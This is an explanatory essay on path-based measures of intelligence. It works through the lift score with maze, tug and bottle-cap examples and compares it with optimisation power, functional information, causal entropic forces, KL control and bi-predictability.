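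The figure of 0.88 nats also measures how strongly each run supports the conclusion that the program is on. Suppose an observer starts at even odds and sees only whether the robot leaves by a rare exit. If the program is on, each run adds an average of 0.88 to the natural logarithm of the odds that it is on. Odds of 100 to one have a natural logarithm of 4.6, so the observer will typically reach them in five or six runs.

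The bound works in only one direction, because a program can change the probabilities a great deal without any lift, as the faulty program that circled the inner loop did.

### The ceiling

No probability can exceed 1, so the largest possible lift comes from setting P = 1:

(1 − δ)/δ = 1/δ − 1

For δ = 0.001, this is 999. Every program that always leaves by the tunnel or the hatch gets that score, however it finds its way. A program that always reaches a one-in-a-million target gets 999,999, because once success is certain, the score depends only on how rare the target is.

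An experimenter can therefore raise a score without changing the robot. A program that always leaves by the hatch scores 999 when the target is "tunnel or hatch". If the experimenter narrows the target to the hatch alone, δ falls to 0.0004 and the same program scores 2,499.

A system that misclassifies which outcomes are valid has a lower maximum lift. Chattopadhyay analyses a system that classifies some invalid trajectories as valid and makes every trajectory it classifies as valid more likely by the same factor. Suppose the robot's map shows the drain as another exit. The program then steers towards three outcomes with a total baseline probability of 0.002, and it can make them at most 500 times as likely because their total probability can't exceed 1. Its lift therefore can't exceed 499, and at that limit the robot ends up in the drain half the time.

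For a fixed baseline and target, the lift is P/δ − 1, which rises linearly with P, so it ranks systems in the same order as their success rates at that target. Two people comparing steering programs in the same maze could use either measure and pick the same winner if they agreed on which exits count. The path-based account gives a different ranking only when the systems have different targets or baselines, which is also when the choice of δ matters most.

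### Is it a fault to reward long shots?

Suppose another robot, in a far bigger maze, reaches a one-in-a-million target once in every 1,000 tries. Its lift is (0.001 − 0.000001)/0.000001 = 999. This is higher than the lift of 199 for the program that succeeded one time in five, and equal to the lift of a program that always reaches a one-in-a-thousand target.

| Baseline chance, δ | Chance with the system, P | Lift | Minimum KL divergence |
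|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 199 | 0.88 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | certain | 999 | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.006 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | certain | 999,999 | 13.8 nats |

There is a good case for rewarding difficulty in this way. A mathematician who solves one in 1,000 problems that are nearly hopeless for everyone else may well be more intelligent than one who reliably solves easy problems. A success rate doesn't show this without some account of how hard the problems were, which δ provides.

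The usefulness of a small chance of success also depends on whether one can try again, but the lift is the same either way. In some searches, such as a search for a proof that a computer can check, it is easy to make thousands of attempts and to recognise a success. If the attempts are independent, 1,000 of them at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with about 0.1 per cent at the baseline rate. A pilot landing a plane gets only one attempt, so a 999 in 1,000 chance of failure is intolerable whatever the baseline was.

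The two systems that score 999 differ more than a thousandfold in their minimum divergence, shown in the last column of the table, and the lift does not capture this difference. An observer who starts out undecided needs to see only one success by the reliable system to reach odds of 1,000 to one that it is doing something. With the long-shot system, the observer would typically need nearly 800 runs to reach odds of even 100 to one.

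The definition seems intended to reward difficulty, so the long-shot result isn't a mistake in the formula. The weakness is that a single number mixes how hard the target was with how reliably the system reached it. Researchers could avoid this by reporting δ and P alongside the lift. Chattopadhyay writes δ as a subscript on his symbol for the lift, which shows that each score applies to a particular choice of δ, but he also places systems with very different targets on one scale.

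### The double-logarithmic scale

That scale runs from passive matter through simple controllers and text generators to imaginary machines that sort gas molecules by speed. The lifts run from 0 to numbers with more than two quadrillion digits, so Chattopadhyay takes logarithms twice:

L = log₁₀(lift + 1)

Λ = log₁₀(L + 1)

Adding 1 before taking each logarithm makes L and Λ both 0 when the lift is 0, since zero has no logarithm. A lift of 199 gives L = 2.30 and Λ = 0.52, a lift of 999 gives 3 and 0.60, and a lift of 999,999 gives 6 and 0.85.

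L is useful on its own because it measures the rarity of the target in powers of ten, minus a penalty for failures. This follows from lift + 1 being equal to P/δ. Reaching a one-in-a-million target once in 1,000 tries gives an L of 6 − 3 = 3. Reaching a one-in-a-thousand target one time in five gives an L of 3 − 0.7 = 2.3.

When the improvements at each stage of a task multiply, their L values add, so long tasks can produce very high scores. Suppose a robot always takes the correct turn at two-way junctions, where the unsteered robot guesses. Over ten junctions, the chance of a perfect run rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, which gives an L of about 3. Over twenty, it rises from about 1 in a million to certainty, which gives an L of about 6, although the robot is doing the same thing for longer. For text, Chattopadhyay also gives a per-symbol version, which corrects for length by dividing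 the logarithm of the lift by the length of the text.

Taking the second logarithm makes the numbers easier to print but harder to interpret. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 on the Λ scale takes a roughly sevenfold increase in P/δ, while going from 1.1 to 1.2 takes an increase of about 1,800-fold. Chattopadhyay points out that Λ changes little when the inputs are somewhat wrong, which is useful when they are rough estimates. But it also changes little when one system has ten times the lift of another. Λ is undefined for lifts of −0.9 or below, such as the lift of −1 for the program that always leaves by the front door, because L + 1 is then zero or negative.

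The scale ranks lifts, but equal steps on it don't correspond to equal amounts of anything obvious. Some people doubt that intelligence comes in amounts at all. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus about similar talk in the AI industry, objects that being able to score a performance doesn't show that a single quantity lies behind the score.

### Realised and potential lift

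The scores so far are all *realised lift*, which depends on what the system actually makes more probable. Chattopadhyay also defines *potential lift*, the best lift the system could achieve inside its own simulation of the world, including through actions it never takes.

Suppose the robot has an accurate map and works out a route to the hatch, but a loose cable keeps the steering commands from reaching the wheels. The robot bumps around just as it would with the program off, so its realised lift is 0. In its own simulation, where the cable is intact, the route raises the chance of reaching the hatch from 0.001 to 0.9, so the robot's potential lift is 899.

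Something like this distinction between realised and potential lift seems necessary, because pulling out a cable doesn't make the steering program less intelligent, and being paralysed doesn't make a person less intelligent. The perfect weather forecaster has no realised lift, but it might have a large potential lift if it could also work out how to act on its forecasts.

Potential lift is much harder to measure than realised lift. An observer could estimate realised lift by comparing many runs with the program on and many with it off, without examining the robot's internals. Potential lift depends on what the system simulates, so two robots that behave identically could have different values. Unlike realised lift, it is therefore not behavioural even in the broad sense. To measure it, someone has to find the simulation inside the system and work out what it represents. This may be easy for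 a chess program that prints the moves it considers, but it is much harder for a brain or a large neural network.

Potential lift can also be misleading. If the robot's map shows a tunnel where there is really a wall, the program may find a route that succeeds every time in simulation and never in the maze. A high value is therefore informative only if the simulation is accurate. Chattopadhyay's theorems on self-simulation concern how accurately a system must pick out the rare valid futures.

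### How it differs from its neighbours

Chattopadhyay compares his definition with three better-known ones, including Legg and Hutter's, which averages reward over all computable environments. Lift instead compares the probability of one specified set of outcomes with its probability under one specified baseline. This makes lift easier to calculate, but a system doesn't have to be general to score highly. A machine that only opened one model of safe could have an enormous lift. For text generators, Chattopadhyay defines an average over many prompts or tasks, but someone has to choose them.

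Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. Chattopadhyay instead measures how much a success changes the probabilities of trajectories, given a fixed baseline, valid set and resolution. Lift doesn't depend on how the system became able to succeed. Suppose a programmer typed the route to the hatch into one robot, and another robot found it by exploring. If both now reach the hatch equally often from the same baseline, they have the same lift. Chollet's complaint that a chess program may display its programmers' intelligence therefore also applies to lift.

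The third comparison is with the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which describes perception and action as ways of minimising variational free energy. This is roughly an upper limit on how surprising a system's sensations are, given its model of the world. Chattopadhyay instead measures how the system's actions change the probabilities of the rare valid trajectories, whatever internal process produces those actions.

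The formula for lift doesn't refer to heat or energy, despite the name "thermodynamic intelligence". The name makes more sense for physical systems, where the baseline is how matter behaves when nothing steers it, and physics can sometimes supply the baseline probabilities. Roughly speaking, according to the fluctuation theorem, a process that produces an amount of entropy s, in suitable units, is eˢ times as likely as the matching process that reduces entropy by the same amount. For s = 10, this factor is about 22,000. A device that reliably made entropy fall by that much in part of a system would be producing a very improbable outcome, and its improbability could be calculated rather than guessed. The device would still need energy for its measurements, memory and control, but Chattopadhyay doesn't subtract that energy from the device's score.

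A related proposal, *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026), does count energy. It separates what a system can do from how efficiently it learns, and measures efficiency as the useful information the system gains divided by the energy it dissipates in gaining it. Information is useful if it helps the system predict or control what matters for its survival or goals. Like Chattopadhyay, Djordjevic needs a rule for what counts, but he applies it to what is inside the system instead of to the outcomes.

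The two approaches agree in simple cases. In one of Djordjevic's examples, two agents each go through eight training episodes in which one of two actions is correct. One learns the clue that indicates the correct action, and the other memorises an irrelevant detail. Each stores one bit and, at the theoretical minimum, dissipates the same energy, but only the first agent's bit is useful information. Lift also distinguishes the agents if the target is to get all eight episodes right. An agent that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of doing so, so the agent that knows the clue has a lift of 255, while the other agent is still guessing and has a lift of 0.

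They can differ on a system that has large effects but nothing useful inside. Djordjevic argues that causal impact is not enough for intelligence, since a system can have a large impact and still be brittle or destroy itself. In the maze, someone could install a ramp that funnels any wandering robot towards the hatch. If the ramp counts as the system and the maze without it as the baseline, the ramp could have a realised lift of several hundred, although it has learned nothing and represents nothing. Chattopadhyay has reason to resist this conclusion because he holds that high lift requires an internal simulation that accurately identifies the rare valid futures, and a ramp has no simulation.

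## How had the effect on outcomes been measured before?

Before Chattopadhyay's preprint, researchers working on computer networks, biological molecules and AI safety had each developed a way to score a system by how unlikely its results would otherwise have been. In a simple case, some of these scores equal lift. His discussion does not compare lift with any of them. The closest related thermodynamic concept he names is semantic information, roughly the information a system needs to stay alive.

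### Counting the alternatives

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, wanted to design large groups of learning programs that serve a common goal with little or no central control, such as the routers that pass messages around a network. They needed a way to tell how well each program was doing. A router's raw delivery time is a poor guide, because the other routers may have clogged the network and left it with no fast route at all. They therefore held the other programs' states fixed and compared what a program did with what it could have done instead. Its score is the share of those alternatives that would have done no better:

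ε = Σ μ(a) · [1 if U(a) ≤ U(actual), otherwise 0]

where *a* runs over the alternatives, U measures how well things turn out, and the weights μ(a) add up to 1. (Wolpert and Tumer write the sum as an integral.) Suppose a router can choose among eight routes, all with equal weight, and picks the second fastest. Seven of the eight, counting the one it picked, are no faster, so it scores 7/8, or 0.875.

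They call this number the program's intelligence. It applies to a single course of events and doesn't separate luck from skill, so a program that found the best route by luck scores 1. When every program in a group scores 1, none of them could do better by changing only its own choice, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The score doesn't reflect how much there was to choose from. The best of two routes and the best of a million both score 1. A logarithm solves this problem, and Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, proposed a measure that needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of saying how many there are:

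optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

If a system achieves the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, and −log₂(2/8) is 2 bits.

| Result | Wolpert and Tumer's score | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Second best of 8 | 0.875 | 2 bits |
| Best of 8 | 1 | 3 bits |
| Best of 1,048,576 | 1 | 20 bits |

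Each extra bit means that the system hit a target half as large. Yudkowsky also interprets the number of bits as how surprised someone would be by such a good outcome if they believed that nothing was optimising.

Biologists already had nearly the same formula. In a short article in *Nature* in 2003, Jack Szostak proposed to measure the *functional information* of a molecule by how rarely a random sequence would do the same job at least as well. Robert Hazen, Szostak and two colleagues developed the idea in 2007 and wrote it as

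I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where F(E) is the share of all possible configurations that perform the function to degree E or better. RNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, RNA sequences ten letters long. Suppose that 64 of them bind some target at least as tightly as the molecule in the test tube does. That is one in 16,384, so the molecule has 14 bits of functional information. The figure is the same whether evolution, a chemist or chance produced the molecule, and nobody would call the molecule intelligent because of it.

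### When lift and optimisation power agree

Lift plus one equals P/δ, so in base-2 logarithms

log₂(lift + 1) = log₂(1/δ) − log₂(1/P)

If the system always hits the target, P is 1 and the last term disappears. If the baseline also makes all N outcomes equally likely, a target of the best *k* outcomes has δ = k/N. The remaining term is then log₂(N/k), which is the optimisation power of the worst outcome in the target. For the top two of eight outcomes, δ is 1/4. A system that always hits this target has a lift of 3, and log₂ 4 is 2 bits, as before.

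Chattopadhyay's estimate for human prose is an example of this. He treats about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences as equally likely, supposes that about ten million of them are outstanding, and assumes that an expert who sets out to write an outstanding sentence succeeds. Lift plus one is then 5 × 10¹⁴, which he could have reported as about 49 bits of optimisation power.

The two measures give different answers when either condition fails. In the larger maze, the steering program got the robot out by the tunnel or the hatch one time in five, compared with a baseline of one in 1,000, so log₂(lift + 1) is about 7.6 bits. If we ignore the baseline and count the five possible endings equally, with the hatch ranked best and the tunnel second, leaving by the tunnel is worth only log₂(5/2), or about 1.3 bits.

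The target for lift is also chosen in advance by the experimenter, whereas the target for optimisation power is "at least as good as whatever happened". A program that picks at random among eight outcomes therefore gets 3 bits of optimisation power for the best one, 2 bits for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst. It averages about 1.1 bits, although its lift is 0 for any target fixed beforehand.

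### What optimisation power leaves out

Yudkowsky distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The formula measures only optimisation, leaving out the resources used and the range of problems the system can handle. Commenters on his post found several cases where these omissions matter.

One complaint was that the formula ignores the number of trials. A program that draws 1,000 outcomes at random and keeps the best typically scores about ten bits, as does a planner that works out an equally good outcome and goes straight to it. The score therefore doesn't show whether a system used brute force. Brute force does soon require a lot of computation, however, since every further ten bits takes about a thousand times as many draws.

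The same commenter complained that the number depends mostly on the size of the problem space. If someone adds eight worthless options to the original eight, the second-best outcome scores 3 bits instead of 2, because it is now among the top two of sixteen. Yet avoiding obviously worthless options takes hardly any skill.

A small target can also be easy to hit. Another commenter compared two tasks, each to fill a file with ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two files qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the file must play as a nice-sounding song. Far more files qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the song takes much more work than the first file, which a few lines of code can produce. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see the short program that solves it. Someone who could only try files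 at random would find it harder than the second.

He therefore wanted to keep optimisation power separate from how impressive a result is, which depends on who is looking. People tend not to be impressed by a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. The effort also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, wrote the program once, but the machine has to search for good moves in every game. This is a reasonable defence of the formula as a measure of results, but it means that anyone who wants to measure intelligence has to add effort and breadth separately.

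Other things besides intelligence can make an unlikely outcome happen. One early comment mentioned wealth and power, and a lucky fool who learns the password to a huge bank account would suddenly be able to do a great deal too. (Alex Flint's 2020 definition of optimisation instead asks whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance, a test that a bottle cap fails.)

A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimiser than it seems. The formula uses the probability of doing this well *or better* without one, much as a p-value does. To weigh the evidence, an observer also needs the probability of this particular outcome if an optimiser is present. A commenter pointed out that if we knew any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a ten-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimiser, even though only one unoptimised outcome in 1,024 would be at least as good.

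A further difficulty arises if the observer has to guess what the optimiser wanted. For any string of 30 coin flips, we can imagine a mind that wanted exactly that string, and relative to that mind's preferences the string counts as 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky's solution is to infer a mind with a goal only if doing so shortens the whole description of what we observe, including the description of the goal. Describing an arbitrary string of 30 flips as somebody's goal takes about 30 bits, as many as writing the string down, so inferring a mind does not shorten the description.

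Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence less formally in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the work of predicting the world and steering it. Optimisation power is roughly a measure of the steering alone.

### Attempts at repair

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post on the same forum, starts by replacing the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, which can represent what we expect if the system doesn't act or takes some default action. Two bits now means that the default chance of doing at least this well was 1/4, so adding outcomes that would never happen doesn't change the measure. Yudkowsky had already mentioned "unoptimized probabilities" in his explanation, so this clarifies his measure more than it changes it. It also makes his measure look much more like Chattopadhyay's, because the default distribution is a baseline.

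The post then defines the optimisation power of an *action* as the average optimisation power of the outcomes it might lead to. This removes some of the effect of luck, since a good gamble gets the same score even if it happens to fail. But the default action doesn't score 0, for the reason given above. If the default makes eight outcomes equally likely, its average is 1.1 bits, and this approaches 1.44 bits as the number of outcomes grows. Anyone who wants zero to mean "no optimisation" has to subtract the default's average.

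A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. With three possible outcomes, reaching the second best seems like more of an achievement if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but a ranking treats the two cases alike. Taking account of this requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. The zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a sensible measure shouldn't change when someone switches scales.

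One proposal in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* counts utility upwards from the worst outcome. It asks what share of the default's expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 10 and are equally likely by default. The best outcome supplies 10 of the 11 units, so achieving it is worth −log₂(10/11), or 0.14 bits. Now add an outcome with a utility of −1,000 that has no chance of happening. Measured from the new minimum, the best outcome supplies 1,010 of 3,011 units, and achieving it is worth 1.58 bits. An imaginary disaster has changed the score more than tenfold, and the post rejects the proposal because of this sensitivity. (It describes the score as falling in such cases, but by the verbal definition it rises.)

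Another version comes from the researcher John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising description length. Better outcomes are given shorter descriptions, so that each extra unit of utility saves one bit. An action that raises expected utility by three units then has three more bits of optimisation power. But multiplying every utility by ten turns those three bits into thirty without changing the preferences. The measure only restates utility in bits, and the post ends without a satisfactory alternative.

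In the comments on the post, one reader objected that pressing a button that brings about your favourite world is no harder than pressing a button next to it that gives you a taco, although the first outcome would score far higher. A default distribution doesn't help much with this, because it measures how likely an outcome was without the action, not how difficult the action was. The same reader thought finding the right default distribution was basically the entire problem.

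### Keeping options open

Optimisation power scores a final outcome. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, worked with whole paths instead, and did without a target. They proposed that adaptive behaviour might arise when something pushes a system towards states that leave as many different futures open as possible. Two equations define the push:

S(x₀, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | x₀) · ln Pr(path | x₀)

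F = T · ∇S

The integral covers all the paths the system might take from its present state x₀ over a period τ. Boltzmann's constant, k, gives entropy its physical units. S is largest when the probability is spread over many paths. ∇S points in the direction in which S rises most steeply, and T sets the strength of the push.

Suppose a particle beside a wall has two equally likely futures, and would have eight one step further out. The entropies are k ln 2 and k ln 8, which differ by about 1.39k, so the force pushes the particle away from the wall with an average strength of about 1.39kT per step.

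In their simulation of a particle in a box, the force pushed the particle to the centre, furthest from all the walls. They then simulated a cart with a pole hanging from it on a pivot and applied the force only to the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. They argue that an upright pole can fall to any other angle with little extra energy, so balancing it keeps the most possible futures reachable.

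One simulation copied an experiment on tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc, standing for the animal, was too big to enter a tube that held a small disc. Another small disc lay outside. Under the entropic force, the large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, where it hit the trapped one and freed it. The large disc could then push the freed disc around, which made more futures possible. In another simulation, two discs in separate compartments pulled the ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach of both.

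These results required a force strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics, such as the weight of the pole. The period τ also had to be long enough. For the cart, it had to be longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle, because a force calculated over only a moment would not lift the pole.

Keeping options open is often sensible, but it is a very different aim from reaching a rare valid outcome. It raises causal entropy by spreading probability over many futures, whereas lift rises when a system concentrates probability on a small target. A chess player who only kept options open would be reluctant to finish the game, because no moves would remain. In the maze, keeping options open would keep the robot away from the drain, because a stuck robot has few futures. It would bring the robot out only if the outside offered more possibilities within the period τ than the junctions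 inside.

Something also has to calculate the force, because possible futures don't physically push a real cart. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could estimate the force by simulating many random futures with a model it has learned. Much of the apparent intelligence would then lie in the model and the simulation.

Simon DeDeo, then a research fellow at the Santa Fe Institute, told Inside Science that the paper was "provocative" and "not science as usual". Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that the equations do not produce the force. If time passes in small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. When the random noise is the same everywhere, each step has the same entropy wherever the system is. With noise of variance 1 in one dimension, that is 1.42 nats per step, so ten steps have 14.2 nats whether the particle starts beside the wall or in the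 middle. Because the entropy does not change with the starting position, the force is zero.

Walls could change this if they absorbed the particle, but in these simulations it bounces off them elastically. Kappen treats a path that bounces as the mirror image of an unobstructed one, with the same entropy. He allows that hidden variables might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, but not the particle or pole results. If time is continuous, the path entropy becomes infinite, so one has to measure it relative to a reference process, which the original paper does not specify. If Kappen is right, the published equations don't explain what happens in the simulations, though the simulations may still show something interesting.

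*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) uses a simpler form of the idea. It treats all the futures open to an agent as equally likely, so the probability of each move depends on how many futures it leads to. If a step to the left leads to two possible futures and a step to the right leads to six, the agent should go right three times in four. Kappen's argument is weaker here because the number of open futures can differ from place to place. The model predicts what an agent will do when we know nothing about its goals, but it doesn't show that the agent is intelligent.

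### Paying for changes in probability

The reference process that Kappen found missing is central to *KL control*, an approach to control problems that he and Emanuel Todorov developed in the 2000s. It starts with a baseline P₀ over trajectories and a reward R for each one. The controller may change the probabilities as it likes, but it pays for the change in proportion to the KL divergence. It looks for the distribution P that makes

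average reward − λ · D(P ‖ P₀)

as large as possible, where λ is the price of one nat of divergence. The best distribution has a simple form:

P*(ω) = P₀(ω) · exp(R(ω)/λ) / Z

The formula multiplies each trajectory's baseline probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The small maze shows how this works. Let λ be 1, and let escape by either route have a reward of 2.2, or more exactly ln 9, so that the exponential factor is 9 for the two escapes and 1 for the two failures. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 9/8 and 9/8. They add up to 3, so dividing each by 3 gives the last column:

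| Trajectory | Baseline P₀ | Steering program | KL control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Inner loop | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Long route out | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Short route out | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Divergence from baseline | 0 | 0.875 bits | 0.79 bits |

Both kinds of steering get the robot out three times in four, but KL control does it with less divergence. The steering program's extra divergence comes from shifting probability among the escapes towards the short route, and among the failures towards one kind, and neither shift brings any reward here. KL control's divergence is 0.79 bits, the lower bound found earlier by describing the maze only as "out" and "not out". It reaches that bound because it multiplies the probabilities of all the escapes by one factor and those of all the failures by another.

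With this penalty, making escape certain would also be a mistake. The best possible result is 0.75 × 2.2 minus a penalty of 0.55 nats, or about 1.1. Certain escape would gain the full 2.2 but incur a penalty of at least ln 4, or 1.39 nats, leaving at most about 0.8. Lift has no such penalty, so certain escape would score highest on it.

For a physical system, the cost has a concrete meaning. Kappen gives the formula for a system that noise shakes at random while a controller pushes it. In one dimension, the divergence between the paths with and without the push is

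D = average of ½ ∫ u² / ν dt

where u is the strength of the push at each moment and ν is the variance of the noise per unit of time. A steady push of 2 for three seconds costs 6 nats if ν is 1, but only 1.5 nats if ν is 4. In a noisy system, the same push is harder to tell apart from chance, so it departs less from the baseline.

KL control is a method for choosing actions, and someone has to supply the rewards. But it shows how a path-based score could include a penalty for changing the probabilities. The penalty depends on the size of the statistical change, which need not match the fuel, money or computing time that a real controller uses.

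### What the action adds

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a way of separating what a system's actions contribute from what its surroundings supply. Their preprint, which has three authors at the company Semarx Research and two at universities, considers a state S, an action A and the state that follows, S′. It uses two standard quantities. The entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about it in bits, and the mutual information MI is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. They define

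bi-predictability = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

and split the numerator into

MI(S, A; S′) = MI(S; S′) + MI(A; S′ | S)

The first term on the right measures how well the present state alone predicts the next one, and they attribute it to the environment. The other term measures how much knowing the action as well as the state improves that prediction.

Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and turns left or right on the toss of a coin. The state and the action then have an entropy of one bit each. What happens next can depend on both of them or on only one:

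| What decides the next room | Supplied by the state | Added by the action | Bi-predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting room and turn together (four possible rooms) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Starting room only (two possible rooms) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1/3 |
| Turn only (two possible rooms) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1/3 |

The last two rows have the same bi-predictability, although the robot's turn has no effect in one and decides everything in the other. The split is therefore more useful than bi-predictability alone for finding out what a system contributes.

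Hafez and colleagues prove that bi-predictability can't exceed 1/2 in any classical system, and they argue that it stays below 1/2 in a system with actions. The robot in the top row of the table acts and still reaches 1/2. They would not count it as an agent, because its outcomes are perfectly predictable both forwards and backwards, and they also require an agent's outcomes to be harder to predict in one direction than the other. But only a system that is perfectly predictable in both directions can reach 1/2, so their definition of an agent already excludes any system that does.

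They measured a bi-predictability of about 0.48 in simulations of a double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 in trained programs that control a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah. A higher value doesn't mean more intelligence, and they don't claim that it does. In their view, intelligence also requires a system to learn, to monitor its own bi-predictability and to change what it observes and does when the value shifts. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence.

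The measure worked better for detecting disturbances. In tests that disturbed the running programs, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to the observations, a monitor that used bi-predictability and three related signals detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, while one that used only the reward detected 44 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the first monitor, because any one of its four signals could raise an alarm. But bi-predictability alone was still faster than the reward, taking a median of 74 time windows to react compared with 184.

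Even the more useful half of the split measures influence rather than success. A robot that tosses a coin at each junction can add a full bit if its turns lead to different places, even if none of them is the way out. A program that always takes the correct turn adds nothing, because the robot's position already determines its action. The split therefore assigns the whole result to the environment, even though the program may have raised the chance of escape from one in a million to certainty. Lift captures this increase because its baseline is the robot without the program, whereas the split depends only on variation in the program's own actions.

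## Who decides the baseline and what counts as valid?

A system's lift depends partly on the system and partly on the baseline an analyst chooses and the outcomes the analyst counts as valid. If those choices largely determine the lift, it may reflect the analyst more than the system. This is probably the most serious objection to path-based accounts.

### Four baselines for one tug

Suppose a robot tug pushes a raft down a wide river towards a small dock, and the raft reaches the dock eight times in ten. To calculate the lift, someone has to decide how often the raft would get there "without" the tug. They could imagine the tug absent, or scrambled, with its parts in a random heap on the raft. They could also imagine it idle, with its engine off, or pushing in random directions. With invented numbers:

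| Baseline | What the raft does | Chance of reaching the dock | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tug absent | Drifts with the current | 1 in 100 | 79 |
| Tug scrambled | Sits low under the scrap and runs aground | 1 in 1,000 | 799 |
| Tug idle | Drifts with the dead tug acting as a rudder | 1 in 50 | 39 |
| Random actions | Zigzags across the river | 1 in 20 | 15 |

The same tug doing the same job scores from 15 to 799, depending on the baseline. None of these scores is wrong, because each measures a different contribution. Comparing the tug with an empty river measures everything its presence adds, including the effect of its hull. Comparing it with an idle tug measures the effect of running its engine. Comparing it with a tug that pushes at random measures only the effect of choosing where to push, since both tugs use the same power. This last comparison seems closest to what people mean by intelligence,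 because a stronger engine doesn't make a tug more intelligent.

But there are many ways to act at random. A tug that picks left or right at random every second makes 3,600 pushes in an hour. These mostly cancel out, typically leaving about 60 seconds' worth of pushing one way (the square root of 3,600). A tug that picks only once a minute typically ends up with nearly eight minutes' worth. It wanders over much more of the river, so its chance of hitting the dock will be different.

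In the maze, the lift is undefined for three of the four baselines. A robot that is absent, in pieces or switched off never leaves, so δ is 0 and calculating the lift would mean dividing by zero.

Two tugs with the same target and baseline still rank by their success rates, as steering programs in one maze do, so changing the shared baseline doesn't change their order. But the order can change if each tug is compared with its own idle state. Suppose a rival tug gets the raft to the dock nine times in ten, and its hull is so well shaped that the raft arrives one time in ten even with the engine off. The rival scores 89 to the first tug's 79 when both are compared with an empty river, but 8 to 39 when each is compared with its own idle state.

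Text has the same problem. Chattopadhyay allows the baseline to be a simple model of which letters tend to follow which, a weaker language model, or a fixed method of choosing words. Take a system that always writes one particular phrase of 20 characters. Its lift is about 4 × 10²⁸ compared with random typing on 27 keys, but about a million compared with a small language model that gives each character of the phrase a probability of 1/2.

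### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objects to any definition that counts a system as optimising for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be with the system absent or scrambled. His best-known counterexample is a bottle cap. Suppose an open bottle in a rucksack keeps its water all day one time in 1,000, and a closed one keeps it 999 times in 1,000. The cap then has a lift of 998, almost the same as that of a steering program that always finds a one-in-a-thousand exit. Yet the cap is a rigid object that isn't trying to keep water in the bottle, though its designer was.

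The example works better against some baselines than others. A cap has no actions, so an idle cap and a working cap are the same. If the baseline is an idle cap, the cap's lift is 0, which seems right.

Filan's other example, the human liver, is harder to deal with. A person whose liver stopped working could not earn money, so the liver greatly raises the chance of a good bank balance, but it clearly isn't optimising for money. An idle or random baseline doesn't help here as it did with the cap, because a liver that did nothing or released chemicals at random would kill its owner.

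The liver has a high lift for both its owner's health and their bank balance, and the lift calculation doesn't determine which is its real target. Somebody who already knows what livers do has to pick one. They could sensibly pick health, because the liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health.

### The backup player

Filan also found a case that goes wrong in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. She doesn't know that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Alice could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible for shooting him.

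In Filan's version, he is playing Go, thinking hard and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is sitting behind him and will take over, playing even better, if Filan starts making bad moves or vanishes. Suppose Filan wins 70 per cent of games against this opponent and Shin would win 99 per cent. With Filan's absence as the baseline, his lift is (0.70 − 0.99)/0.99, or about −0.29. He is clearly trying to win and is good at it, yet his lift is lower than a bottle cap's. Random moves don't work as a baseline either, because Shin would take over in that case too.

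Real systems often have backups. If an aircraft has two identical autopilots and either can land it alone, removing one doesn't change the chance of a safe landing, so each has a lift of 0. Removing both would make a safe landing far less likely, so the pair has a very high lift.

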